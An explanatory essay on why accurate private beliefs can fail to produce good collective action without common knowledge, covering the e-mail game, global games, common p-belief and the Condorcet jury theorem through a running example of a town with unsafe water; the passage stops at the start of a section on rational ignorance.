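# Why accurate private beliefs do not secure good collective decisions without common knowledge

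## The claim and the concepts it uses

Philosophers and game theorists call a fact common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A fact can be far from common knowledge even when every member of the group knows it. This difference matters for collective decisions because voters, traders and protesters act partly on what they think other people believe.

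In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, the tap water has become unsafe. An engineer at the waterworks finds out but fears for her job, so she writes to every household in confidence, wording each letter as if its reader were the only person she was telling. Every resident reads the letter and believes it. The council would repair the water main if 400 households signed a demand, but anyone who signs with only a few others achieves nothing and gets a reputation for talking down house prices. Each resident expects to be alone in signing, so nobody signs, and the households keep boiling their water even though they all want the repair.

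### Knowing a fact and knowing who else knows it

Each resident has private knowledge, in that she knows the water is unsafe but has no information about whether anyone else knows. The fact is also mutual knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. But the residents lack common knowledge. They stay at home because of their higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe, or about what other people believe others believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives a more everyday example, in which every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that only she knows until one of them mentions it aloud.

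Finding out that a neighbour knows may not be enough. Suppose Ruth sees the engineer's letter on Omar's kitchen table and Omar sees Ruth's, but neither notices the other looking. Ruth now knows that Omar knows. But as far as she can tell, Omar thinks only he knows, and so won't sign. She therefore doesn't sign either, and Omar reasons the same way about her. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls this state reciprocal knowledge in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), and depicts it as two people peering through keyholes at an event and at each other.

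In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe takes the regress a step further with the example of two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. One colleague sees the other look up at the shout and search the crowd for him, but he can't tell whether she saw him. He knows that she heard the shout, but he stays on the bus because she may not know that he heard it. If their eyes meet, each knows that the other heard, each knows that the other knows this, and so on, so they both get off.

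The terminology is inconsistent. In ordinary English, "common knowledge" means an open secret, something most people happen to know, which is nearly the opposite of the technical sense. Linguists have sometimes used "mutual knowledge" for what game theorists call common knowledge, as Pinker did in an earlier book, and some experimenters call a version of mutual knowledge "shared knowledge".

### What an announcement adds when everyone already knows

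Suppose the mayor then reads the engineer's letter aloud in the square with the whole town present. Each resident learns that the other 999 households know what it says, and that they know she knows, even though nobody learns anything new about the water.

An old puzzle, a version of which the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953, shows that announcing something everyone already knows can still give them information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, some diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Suppose two are messy. Each sees the other, so each already knew that someone was messy. But each also thinks her own face may be clean, in which case the other would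 have seen only clean faces and would not have known, before the announcement, that anyone was messy. After the announcement, a lone messy diner would wipe her face at the first ring. When neither does, each realizes that she is messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. By the same reasoning, *k* messy diners all wipe their faces at the *k*th ring. With three, everyone already knew that everyone knew that someone was messy, but the announcement still made a difference because they did not all know that everyone knew that everyone knew it.

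The mathematician Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, turned the endless list of layers into something one can check in a few steps. He begins with a set of possible states of the world and divides it, for each person, into cells of states that the person cannot tell apart. A person knows a fact if it holds throughout the cell she is in. For Ruth and Omar before anyone has looked through a window, four states will do:

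| State | Water | Ruth cannot tell it from | Omar cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have letters | unsafe | Only Ruth has one | Only Omar has one |
| Only Ruth has one | unsafe | Both have letters | Nobody has one |
| Only Omar has one | unsafe | Nobody has one | Both have letters |
| Nobody has one | safe | Only Omar has one | Only Ruth has one |

In the true state, Ruth and Omar both have letters, so both know that the water is unsafe. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true one by a chain of steps, each to a state that Ruth or Omar could not rule out in the state before. Here Ruth cannot rule out the state in which only she has a letter, and in that state Omar could not rule out the one in which nobody has a letter and the water is safe. Ruth therefore thinks it possible that Omar thinks it possible that the water is safe.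 The mayor's reading creates a new state, "the mayor told us both", that neither of them confuses with any other, so no chain of steps from it reaches a state in which the water is safe.

No one works through infinitely many layers, and David Lewis, who published the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, did not suppose that anyone does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of his account, a fact becomes common knowledge through a public state of affairs, such as the reading in the square, that meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe that the reading took place; the reading gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it took place; and it gives everyone reason to believe that the water is unsafe. If the residents also share standards of inference and background information, and know that they do, then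 they have reason to believe every layer of the hierarchy, whether or not anyone thinks it through. Pinker suggests that people actually have something simpler in mind, a sense that the thing is out there for all to see.

Under Lewis's conditions, an announcement can fail to produce common knowledge even when everyone hears it. If half the town thinks the mayor is a liar, or merely suspects that the other half thinks so, the hierarchy does not form. The conditions also do not require the fact to be true, so a town can come to a common belief in a falsehood in the same way. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge" for that reason. Models of how close a real group must come to the full hierarchy before it can act include common p-belief, which requires a high probability at each layer instead of certainty, and the electronic mail game, in which two players' confirmations can get lost.

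### Coordination and free riding

Publicity helps the town only because of what the residents want. Suppose a successful demand is worth 5 to a household that signed it, since the council starts with the signers' pipes, and 4 to a household that did not. A failed demand is worth −2 to a household that signed it and 0 to one that did not. Signing is then better than abstaining by 1 if the demand succeeds and worse by 2 if it fails. A resident who puts the chance of success at *p* (and ignores the small chance that hers is the deciding signature) should therefore sign when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* is above two-thirds. She needs evidence about her neighbours to reach that threshold, because more private evidence about the water will not raise *p* far enough.

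This is a coordination game, where an action benefits those who take it only if enough others take it too. It has two stable outcomes, one where everybody signs and one where nobody does. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, gives the example of a march that millions would join provided a million others came. Everyone marching and everyone staying at home are both self-reinforcing. The mayor's reading makes the better outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because residents who all know about the water, and know that they all know, can still expect one another to do nothing.

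The town would face a different problem, free riding, if signing took an afternoon and the council repaired the streets in the same order whoever signed. Each household would then do best to let the others sign, however well it knew what they thought. Free riding arises because a repaired main is close to a non-excludable good, one whose benefits nobody can withhold from people who did not contribute to it. (A good is non-rival, a separate property, if one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, as with the news about the water.) Announcements do little against free riding. Chwe points out that a group has to change people's motives, for example with penalties for shirkers or the prospect of future dealings, though he adds that getting people to join in the penalties is usually another coordination problem. Whether a town's shared understanding is itself a non-excludable good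 needs a separate argument.

Egypt offers a real example similar to the silent town. The price of a loaf had not changed for years when Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, and riots followed. Chwe recounts that later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice that her own loaf was smaller or tasted odd, but she could not tell how many others had noticed, whereas a new price is the same event for every buyer. This explanation is plausible and the case illustrates the idea well, but it isn't a test of the idea, because a price rise is also faster and harder to miss than a gradual change in the loaf, and people might riot over one and tolerate the other for that reason alone.

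### From Schelling to Pinker

David Hume argued in 1740 that people can act in concert only if they know what behaviour to expect of one another. Modern work on the problem begins with the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) considers a couple who lose each other in a department store with no plan for meeting. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because each one's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Each looks instead for a place so obvious that both will be sure it is obvious to both. Such an option is called a focal point. The townspeople need one too, because after the mayor has spoken they must still settle on a day and a form of protest. The next council meeting would work because it stands out.

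Lewis's *Convention* (1969) built on Schelling and treated conventions, especially those of language, as solutions to coordination problems that hold because everyone expects everyone to keep to them. Lewis used common knowledge to explain how these expectations support one another. The sociologist Morris Friedell had worked out the mathematics of the concept earlier, in a 1967 technical report that he published in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives him priority over both Lewis and Aumann. Chwe named Lewis and Aumann as the originators in 2001, but Lewis and Friedell in 2015.

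Aumann used his definition to prove that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. This can fail if each person only knows the other's current probability. Aumann gives a four-state example in which one person puts the probability at one-half, the other puts it at one-third, and each knows what the other thinks. They can still disagree because the second person cannot be sure that the first knows the one-third figure.

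For some time, economists regarded this work as theory for its own sake. Chwe recalls that when he was a graduate student in the late 1980s, researchers on collective action worried mostly about free riding and much less about how people communicate. *Rational Ritual* applied the concept of common knowledge to ceremonies, rallies and Super Bowl advertisements, and argued that they work partly by letting each member of an audience see that the others are watching. The same gathering can help either a ruler or a revolt. Pinker extends the idea to speculative bubbles, innuendo and polite pretence, and stresses how often people try to keep something from becoming common knowledge. The wide range of cases in both books is a good reason to test the idea, but it doesn't replace testing, because the books mostly interpret cases after the fact.

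### Two claims that are easy to run together

The claim that being right is not enough can mean two things. It can mean that outcomes depend on what other people believe about the facts, so well-informed people suffer from the errors of others. It can also mean that a group can fail to act even when everyone is right about the facts, because its members do not know enough about one another. Either problem can occur in the town without the other.

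Other people's errors can harm residents who are right. Suppose the engineer reaches only 300 households, and the other 700 believe the water is safe because they trust a council leaflet. The council puts a repair levy to a majority vote. A newspaper polls every household and prints the result, so everyone knows what everyone else thinks. The levy fails by 700 votes to 300, and the 300 drink from the same main as their neighbours. They needed 201 more households to be right about the water, and knowing more about one another's beliefs would not have helped. By Aumann's theorem, residents with the same priors could not go on disagreeing once their beliefs were common knowledge, so the two camps must have started from different assumptions, or each must suspect the other of misjudging the evidence. This is not unusual. Aumann remarked that people who respect one another's acumen may still attribute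 a disagreement to the other side's systematic biases.

The original town, with its 1,000 letters, is a pure case of the other claim. Every resident is right about the water, but each wrongly believes she is the only one who knows. Even without that error, residents could still stay at home. A resident who thought there was a 50% chance that 400 others would sign would hold no false belief, but she would stay at home because she needs a chance greater than two in three.

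The remedies therefore differ. Accurate letters to the 700 would get the levy passed, while another round of confidential letters to the silent town would achieve nothing. A public reading can end the silence by creating common knowledge, even if it adds no new facts, but so can a change in the terms of joining. Chwe describes Callisto, a system then in development for survivors of sexual assault, who may each know that a man is an attacker without knowing that anyone else does. It stores a survivor's evidence and forwards it to the authorities only if somebody else submits evidence against the same person. Similarly, if the town's petition were void unless 400 households signed, residents would lose nothing if it failed, so they would sign even with a slim chance of success.

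A visitor to a town with bad water cannot tell from the lack of complaints whether the residents are misinformed, isolated from one another, free riding, or content to boil their water. Distinguishing these cases requires finding out separately what people believe about the facts and what they believe about each other.

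## Models of coordination: how much people must know about one another

Each resident of the silent town would sign only if she put the chance of success above two-thirds. The same stakes give the same threshold for two people, and with two it is easier to trace what each must know about the other. Suppose Ruth and Omar share a broken pipe, which the council will mend if they both complain. Complaining together is worth 1 to each, a lone complainer loses 2, and keeping quiet is worth 0. Ruth should therefore complain only if she thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that Omar will.

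Omar is making the same calculation about her. Game theorists have worked out how confident two such people can become when both reason perfectly but communication is imperfect, and their confidence is often limited to less than two-thirds.

### An endless exchange of confirmations

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein considered two people whose computers confirm a piece of news back and forth over an unreliable line. In a version with Ruth and Omar, the council has money for repairs with probability one-half, and only Ruth finds out whether it does. If it has none, anyone who complains loses 2, whether or not anyone else complains. If there is money, Ruth's computer automatically sends Omar's a message, his confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Ruth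 and Omar then each see how many messages their own computer has sent and decide whether to complain.

If Omar's computer has sent nothing, either there is no money (probability 0.5) or there is money and the first message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The probability that there is no money is therefore 10/11, so he keeps quiet.

Suppose Ruth's computer has sent one message and had no reply. She knows there is money, but she doesn't know whether her message got lost (probability 0.1) or it arrived and Omar's confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that her message got lost is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. In that case Omar's computer has sent nothing and he keeps quiet. The chance that he complains is at most 0.47, which is less than two-thirds, so Ruth keeps quiet too.

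If Omar's computer has sent one confirmation and received no reply, he knows there is money and knows that Ruth knows. By the same arithmetic, he assigns a probability of 0.53 to his confirmation having been lost. Ruth would then be in the position just described and keep quiet, so he keeps quiet too. Each later case follows from the one before it in the same way, so neither of them ever complains, even after a thousand messages.

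A more reliable line hardly helps. If one message in a thousand were lost, 17 messages would all get through 98% of the time, but someone waiting for a reply would still put the probability that her own last message was lost at slightly more than one-half. The payoffs matter more. If complaining alone meant losing only 0.5, the threshold would be one-third, and both could safely complain as soon as the first message arrived.

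The result also depends on the exchange having no agreed end, because there is then always one more confirmation whose absence could mean that the last message never arrived. If Ruth's computer sent a single message and Omar's never replied, she would think it 90% likely that the message had arrived. She could then complain whenever there was money, and he could complain whenever he heard from her. A fixed limit of 17 messages would also work, though less often, because both would complain only if every message got through.

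Other features of the game matter less. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that coordination still fails when the timing is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A town that held a meeting on each street but never one for the whole town could have the same problem.

### Why the approximation has to reach every layer

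Rubinstein's game is related to the coordinated attack problem in computer science. Two generals camp with their divisions on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may catch. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, proved that if a procedure never lets one division attack alone, the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge between them. They also proved that when messages may fail to arrive, communication cannot create common knowledge that would not have existed without it. Under such a procedure, generals who start with no plan to attack therefore never attack.

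Even messengers who always get through cannot create common knowledge if nobody knows how long they will take. Halpern and Moses showed that a group can attain common knowledge only if its members can act simultaneously, which practical computer networks cannot guarantee. If people need common knowledge in the strict sense to coordinate, but can hardly ever have it, it is hard to see how they coordinate at all.

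Many tasks require less than common knowledge. When *k* of the picnickers have sauce on their faces, they need only *k* layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows" to work out who is messy. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge that computers can attain, such as states in which everyone will learn a fact within a fixed time. But no finite number of layers is enough for the generals, who must run no risk of attacking alone.

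Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) defined common *p*-belief, which suits people who, like Ruth, can tolerate some risk. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it probability at least *p*, everyone gives probability at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on through every layer. As with Aumann's definition of common knowledge, we can check this without going through the layers. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives probability at least *p* to its having happened. Monderer and Samet proved that a fact is common *p*-belief exactly when some *p*-evident event has happened that leads everyone to give the fact probability at least *p*.

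A small change to the e-mail game shows the difference. Suppose that whenever there is money, a clerk at the town hall writes separately to Ruth and to Omar. Each letter has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and nobody confirms anything. When Ruth receives her letter, she knows there is money and assigns probability 0.9 to Omar having received his. The event "both letters arrived" is therefore 0.9-evident, and when it happens, there is common 0.9-belief that there is money. Since 0.9 is above the two-thirds needed with these payoffs, Ruth and Omar can each complain on receiving a letter, and neither would do better by keeping quiet. The same holds for any loss rate up to one-third. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) uses a mediator of this kind to show that two people can coordinate when the facts are at most mutual knowledge between them.

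Under the clerk's arrangement, neither of them ever finds out that the other received a letter. In Rubinstein's exchange they may reach hundreds of layers of knowledge, but for any *p* above 0.47, it is never common *p*-belief that there is money. They need a fairly high probability at every layer, and certainty at only the first hundred is not enough.

Common *p*-belief is therefore a good reply to the claim that coordination requires something people cannot attain. It makes joint action possible but not inevitable, since Ruth and Omar could also both ignore the clerk's letters, each correctly expecting the other to do so. Economists have since asked whether a still weaker approximation would do. In a chapter of *Essays on Information Economics* (2025), Veiel, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris compare whole patterns of information. They count two patterns as close if, with high probability,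 there is approximate common knowledge that people's beliefs are nearly the same under both. This is the loosest standard of closeness under which a small change in information never produces a jump in the possible outcomes of a game. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proposes a different approximation, which also applies when there are too many possible states to list, as when a quantity can take any value on a scale.

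### A crowd with accurate private estimates

In Rubinstein's game, everyone knows the truth about the council's money once the first message arrives. In most real cases, people have only estimates, which differ slightly from person to person. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993 to model this. In a global game, each player receives a slightly noisy private signal of the true state, and everyone knows the distribution of the noise.

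In one model, a joint action by a large crowd, such as a strike or a petition, succeeds if the share of people who join reaches θ. Joining costs *c*, and each person who joins gains 1 if the action succeeds, so joiners end up with 1 − *c* if it succeeds and −*c* if it fails. Those who stay out get nothing. If θ were common knowledge and lay between 0 and 1, there would be two stable outcomes, one in which everyone joins and one in which no one does.

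Suppose instead that each person has only a private estimate, equal to θ plus an independent random error. The prior is flat, so before seeing her estimate she had no reason to expect one value of θ more than another. Suppose each person joins if her estimate is below some cut-off *x*₀. The harder the move, the fewer estimates fall below *x*₀, so there is a critical difficulty θ₀ at which the share joining is exactly θ₀ and the move only just succeeds. At that difficulty, a share 1 − θ₀ of the crowd has estimates above *x*₀, and therefore errors larger than *x*₀ − θ₀.

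For a person whose estimate is exactly *x*₀, the move will succeed if the true difficulty θ is at most θ₀, which means that her error is at least *x*₀ − θ₀. With a flat prior, the chance of this is again 1 − θ₀. Because *x*₀ is the cut-off, she must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so the chance of success must equal *c*. Therefore 1 − θ₀ = *c*, and the move succeeds only if θ is at most 1 − *c*.

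The size of the errors does not affect which moves succeed. If *c* is 0.6, moves succeed up to a difficulty of 0.4 and fail between 0.4 and 1, even though everyone would gain 0.4 if they all joined. Better private information does not make any of these failing moves succeed. It only makes people's choices more uniform, so that when estimates are very precise, almost everyone joins a move with a difficulty just below 0.4 and almost nobody joins one just above it.

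When θ is 0.5 and every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, nobody joins, even though everyone knows that half the crowd would be enough. Someone whose estimate is 0.5 can't rule out that another person's is 0.52, and that person can't rule out that somebody else's is 0.54. After about 25 such steps, the chain reaches people who would think the move hopeless even if everyone joined, so they would stay out. Someone with an estimate slightly below 1 would then expect too many others to stay out, so she would stay out too. The same reasoning applies to each slightly lower estimate, down to 0.5.

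The retreat stops at 0.4. A person at its edge doesn't know where her estimate ranks in the crowd, so every share of joiners from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to her, and the chance that the share reaches θ is 1 − θ. At difficulties below 0.4, this chance is more than 0.6 and joining is worthwhile. A matching chain starts at the other end, among people who think the move would succeed even if they joined alone, and climbs to 0.4. Together, the two chains leave only one outcome. Both need a starting point, so the model must allow some possibility, however remote, that the move is hopeless or that it can't fail.

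Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, derive the same threshold for lenders deciding whether to renew a loan, and apply the method to bank runs and currency attacks. They also calculate how many layers of near-certainty people can have and still fail to coordinate. In the two-person game that Carlsson and van Damme used, investing pays θ if the other person invests too and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0, so a higher θ here favors investing. Both would gain by investing together at any θ above 0, but with noisy private signals each invests only if her signal is above one-half. Suppose both see a signal of 0.4. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.006, then by Morris and Shin's formula each is at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure of it, and so on for ten layers. Yet neither invests, because their signals are below one-half.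 If it had been common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both could have invested.

Coordination fails in the e-mail game and the global game for much the same reason. In each, a person on the margin sees only about a one-half chance that the other person will act, and hesitation spreads from her whenever acting requires more confidence than that. Ruth and Omar need a chance of two-thirds. Two people who gained 2 from acting together and lost 1 from acting alone would need only one-third, and a little noise would push them towards acting.

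The single outcome can depend on how many actions players have and whether they can communicate. Veiel shows that when two players each have more than two actions, several outcomes may remain possible despite noisy private signals, depending on the payoffs. Even with two actions, the result assumes that players cannot tell one another what they have seen. Morris and Shin consider a version in which two players announce their signals before choosing. If each gains from the other's investing only when she invests too, both can tell the truth and reach the efficient outcome. But if each benefits even slightly whenever the other invests, whether or not she invests herself, each wants to sound optimistic whatever she has seen, and full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Veiel suggests getting around this by requiring players to buy a worthless token before reporting good news.

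### What a public signal adds

Suppose the crowd also receives a public signal about θ, such as an official estimate on the news. Each person learns from it about both θ and where other people's estimates are likely to be. Someone whose private estimate is much more pessimistic than the official one can guess that most people's estimates are more optimistic than hers. She no longer regards every rank in the crowd as equally likely, so the argument that produced 1 − *c* fails.

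Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a standard deviation of σ for the private estimates and τ for the public one. In this game, more than one outcome is possible when σ/τ² exceeds √(2π), about 2.5. If σ is 0.1, for example, τ must be below about 0.2 for this to happen. Morris and Shin derive a similar condition for their investment game.

With σ = 0.1, τ = 0.15, *c* = 0.6 and an official estimate of 0.5, there are now two stable outcomes. In one, moves succeed up to a difficulty of 0.96, and in the other, only up to 0.01. (The equations have a third solution at 0.66, but a small disturbance would push the crowd away from it.) A move whose true difficulty is 0.5, which was bound to fail when people had only their private estimates, can now attract nearly everyone or nearly no one. The official estimate has this effect even though it is less accurate than each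 person's private estimate, because they all know that the others have it too.

So a public signal makes the good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, as with the mayor's reading in the town. It also makes possible a worse outcome than before. With private estimates alone, moves up to 0.4 always succeeded, but with a public signal even an easy move can fail if people expect it to.

Public news has a large effect even when it is too vague to create several outcomes. If τ is 0.25 in the same example, each person should give the official estimate a weight of only about 14% when estimating θ. Lowering the official estimate from 0.7 to 0.3 therefore changes each person's estimate by less than 0.06. But it raises the difficulty of the hardest move that succeeds from 0.11 to 0.55, because each person expects the others to be encouraged and expects them to expect the same. Morris and Shin call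 this the publicity multiplier. It offers a rational explanation for why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious, though other explanations also fit.

An official who wants moves to succeed therefore takes a risk by publishing θ exactly, which would make it common knowledge. At best, every move up to a difficulty of 1 would then succeed, but at worst every move above 0 would fail, because people who expect nobody else to join have no reason to join. Saying nothing guarantees success up to a difficulty of 0.4, so an official who feared the worst would prefer silence to full disclosure.

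Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, work out what such an official should publish instead, using the example of a regulator who wants investors to keep funding a bank. They judge each policy by the worst outcome that rational investors could produce. The best policy leads all the investors to do the same thing and lets each predict what the others will do, but it does not give them the same beliefs. An investor who sees the bank pass a test should be unable to tell whether the others are investing because the bank is safe whatever they do, or because they expect one another to invest. Some banks are safe only if investors keep funding them, and giving these banks the same verdict as stronger ones protects them from the exposure that publishing the details would bring.

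A plain pass or fail is the best announcement when investors with more favourable private news are also reliably more optimistic about what the others have seen. Otherwise the regulator can gain by disclosing more. Inostroza and Pavan find cases in which the best test passes some weaker banks and fails some stronger ones, because an irregular rule makes it harder for investors to work out together how sound a bank is. Investors need to share an expectation about behaviour, but a shared understanding of the reasons for it can do harm. The policy depends on the regulator being able to commit to a rule in advance and on investors believing that it will follow the rule.

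### Neighbours who see almost the same things

A resident who wants a repair may need only the households next to hers to join in. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, model people who gain α from acting if the state is good and all their neighbours act too, and lose β from acting otherwise. Each person acts if she gives a probability of at least β/(α + β) to both conditions holding, which is again two-thirds for a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. Before deciding, each person sees her own signal and those of everyone within *r* steps of her in the network.

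As *r* grows, everybody becomes almost certain of the true state whatever the shape of the network, but whether they can act on that belief depends on the shape. On an infinite grid, like the blocks of a large city, there is an equilibrium in which people almost always act together in the good state once *r* is large enough. On an infinite line, like houses along a single road, nobody ever acts if the required confidence is high enough, no matter how far each person can see.

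The line does worse than the grid, even though neighbours on the line have almost identical information. Each sees just one signal that the person next door does not, but a single signal is unpredictable, so some doubt about the neighbour always remains, and it builds up from house to house along the road. On the grid, the number of signals that only one of two neighbours can see grows with *r*, and the average of many signals is easy to predict, so each person can be confident of roughly what her neighbour has seen.

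Rospuskova and colleagues point out that coordination can instead be more efficient on the line than on the grid when there is no state to learn about and people only have to settle on one of two equally good conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on.

### Whether people need any of this to coordinate

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman accepts that common knowledge is useful in simplified models but doubts that it explains what people do. The main argument for attributing endless layers of belief to people is that these layers best explain how people coordinate, and Lederman thinks simpler explanations are available. He imagines the two generals returning to court after exchanging seventeen messages and not attacking. One of them tells the king, "With only 17 messages, I just wasn't ready to attack." Lederman takes the absurdity of this scene as a reason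 to reject the theory that leads to it.

Lederman gives an example in which two people have something in plain view and behave exactly as common knowledge is supposed to make them behave, yet cannot have common knowledge of it. This is his answer to the possible reply that seventeen messages are enough to create common knowledge in practice. Morris and Shin's calculations suggest something similar. When two people judge a quantity by eye, with normally distributed errors, it is never common *p*-belief between them that the quantity exceeds any given level, for any *p* above one-half. Yet two people looking at a flooded road can easily agree to turn back.

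Common *p*-belief meets the objection that common knowledge is unattainable, but it doesn't fully answer Lederman, because it too has infinitely many layers. If two people coordinate without even common *p*-belief, something simpler must explain how they do it. Lederman makes a similar argument about conversation. Philosophers of language use the term common ground for what the parties to a discussion accept and take one another to accept, and an influential account gives it the infinitely many layers of common belief. He argues that mutual belief, which requires only that each party believe the proposition, explains conversation at least as well.

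His objection is stronger against the e-mail game than against the global game. Rubinstein's result requires players to carry an induction through as many steps as there are messages, and people who stop after two or three may well complain together and get their pipe mended. The 1 − *c* result does not require such long reasoning. Morris and Shin point out that a person can arrive at the same behaviour with a crude rule, which is to estimate θ, treat every share of joiners as equally likely, and choose the action with the higher expected payoff. If *c* is 0.6, someone who follows the rule joins only when her estimate is below 0.4. Experiments would have to show whether real crowds behave like this, but a worthwhile move could fail even in a crowd of people who had never thought about anyone's higher-order beliefs.

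## Models of voting: when informed voters still lose

The silent town failed because nobody would sign without expecting others to sign. A secret ballot seems to remove this problem. A resident loses nothing by voting for a repair levy that few others support, so she can vote for what she thinks best without guessing what anyone else will do. If most residents are right about the water, the levy passes, even if none of them knows what the others believe.

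Voting is therefore the most favourable case for the idea that accurate private beliefs are enough. *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin* (2014) recounts that Rousseau defended direct democracy but thought that people who lacked information could vote against the common good. A 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet shows how a group can decide well even though each member knows little.

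### How errors can cancel out

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct and everyone wants the correct one. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* gives the example of a trial jury, whose members all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent and differ only in their opinion of the defendant. The theorem has two further assumptions. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one-half, and the voters' errors are independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong tells us nothing about the others. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

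*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* voters out of *n*.

If three voters are each right with probability *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for each voter alone. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 0.98. If *p* is only 0.51, a group of 10,001 also reaches about 0.98. The probability rises towards 1 as the group grows, because the share of correct votes gets closer to *p*, which is above one half.

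According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a very large group is almost certain to be right even if its members differ in ability, as long as their average chance of being right is above one half. But adding weak voters to a small, able group can make the group less reliable. Owen, Grofman and Feld, in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, worked out which distributions of ability make a majority most and least reliable.

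The right option can win even if most voters know nothing. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 voters, 5% know the right answer and the rest toss coins. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, so the right option should get about 52.5% of the vote. Chance typically shifts that share by only about 0.15 percentage points, so the right option is practically certain to win. The economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that real electorates work like this, calls this effect the "miracle of aggregation" in his lecture notes. If it held, the public would choose well even if each voter ignored what everyone else knew.

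### A shared error in a large electorate

Secret voting stops one ballot from influencing another, but it doesn't make voters' errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters read the same reports, learn the same concepts and sit in the same hot jury room. When a shared source misleads one voter, it probably misleads others too.

Suppose everyone in the city relies on a council leaflet. In four elections out of five the leaflet is sound, and each reader votes correctly with probability 0.55. In the fifth it is misleading, and the probability drops to 0.45. Over all elections, each voter is right 53% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority among 100,000 such voters would almost never be wrong. Because they share the leaflet, the majority is wrong in about one election out of five. A larger electorate would do no better.

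The theorem's two assumptions are therefore hard to satisfy together. In elections with a misleading leaflet, voters' errors may well be independent, but each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Averaged over all leaflets, voters are more likely to be right than wrong, but their errors are no longer independent. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this, requiring only that favourable circumstances be at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better under this assumption, but even an enormous group is right only as often as its shared evidence points the right way (plus half of the cases in which the evidence points neither way).

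Now suppose that the leaflet misleads, and that 5% of voters have seen the laboratory results and are always right. The other 95% are right with probability 0.45. The expected correct share is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45, or 47.75%, and the right option almost certainly loses. If the 95% were right with probability 0.48, the share would be 50.6% and the right option would lose only about once in 20,000 such elections. The expected share reaches 50% when that probability is about 0.474.

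A bigger turnout makes the wrong result more likely in the first of these elections. A single voter picked at random is right 47.75% of the time, a random panel of 101 is right about one time in three, and the full electorate is almost never right. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, makes the general point that when voters are more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them drives the probability of a wrong decision towards 1.

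The informed 5% cannot change this by studying harder, since they are already right. Even if they had been right only 99% of the time, perfecting their knowledge would have added 0.05 percentage points to the correct share, whereas a one-point improvement among the other 95% adds 0.95. If the right decision is worth £1,000 to each resident, the three-point improvement in other people's judgement is worth nearly £1,000 to a resident who already knew the answer. She can still act on her knowledge by boiling her own water, but that doesn't get the main repaired.

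Knowing more about what others believe would not help the 5%, just as it would not have helped the 300 households that lost the levy vote.

### Why voters stay uninformed or misinformed

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that most citizens have good reason not to inform themselves about politics. Economists call this rational ignorance. A passage reproduced in *Part 18*, a textbook chapter from Whatcom Community College, describes a citizen who "realizes that his vote has almost no chance of influencing the outcome".

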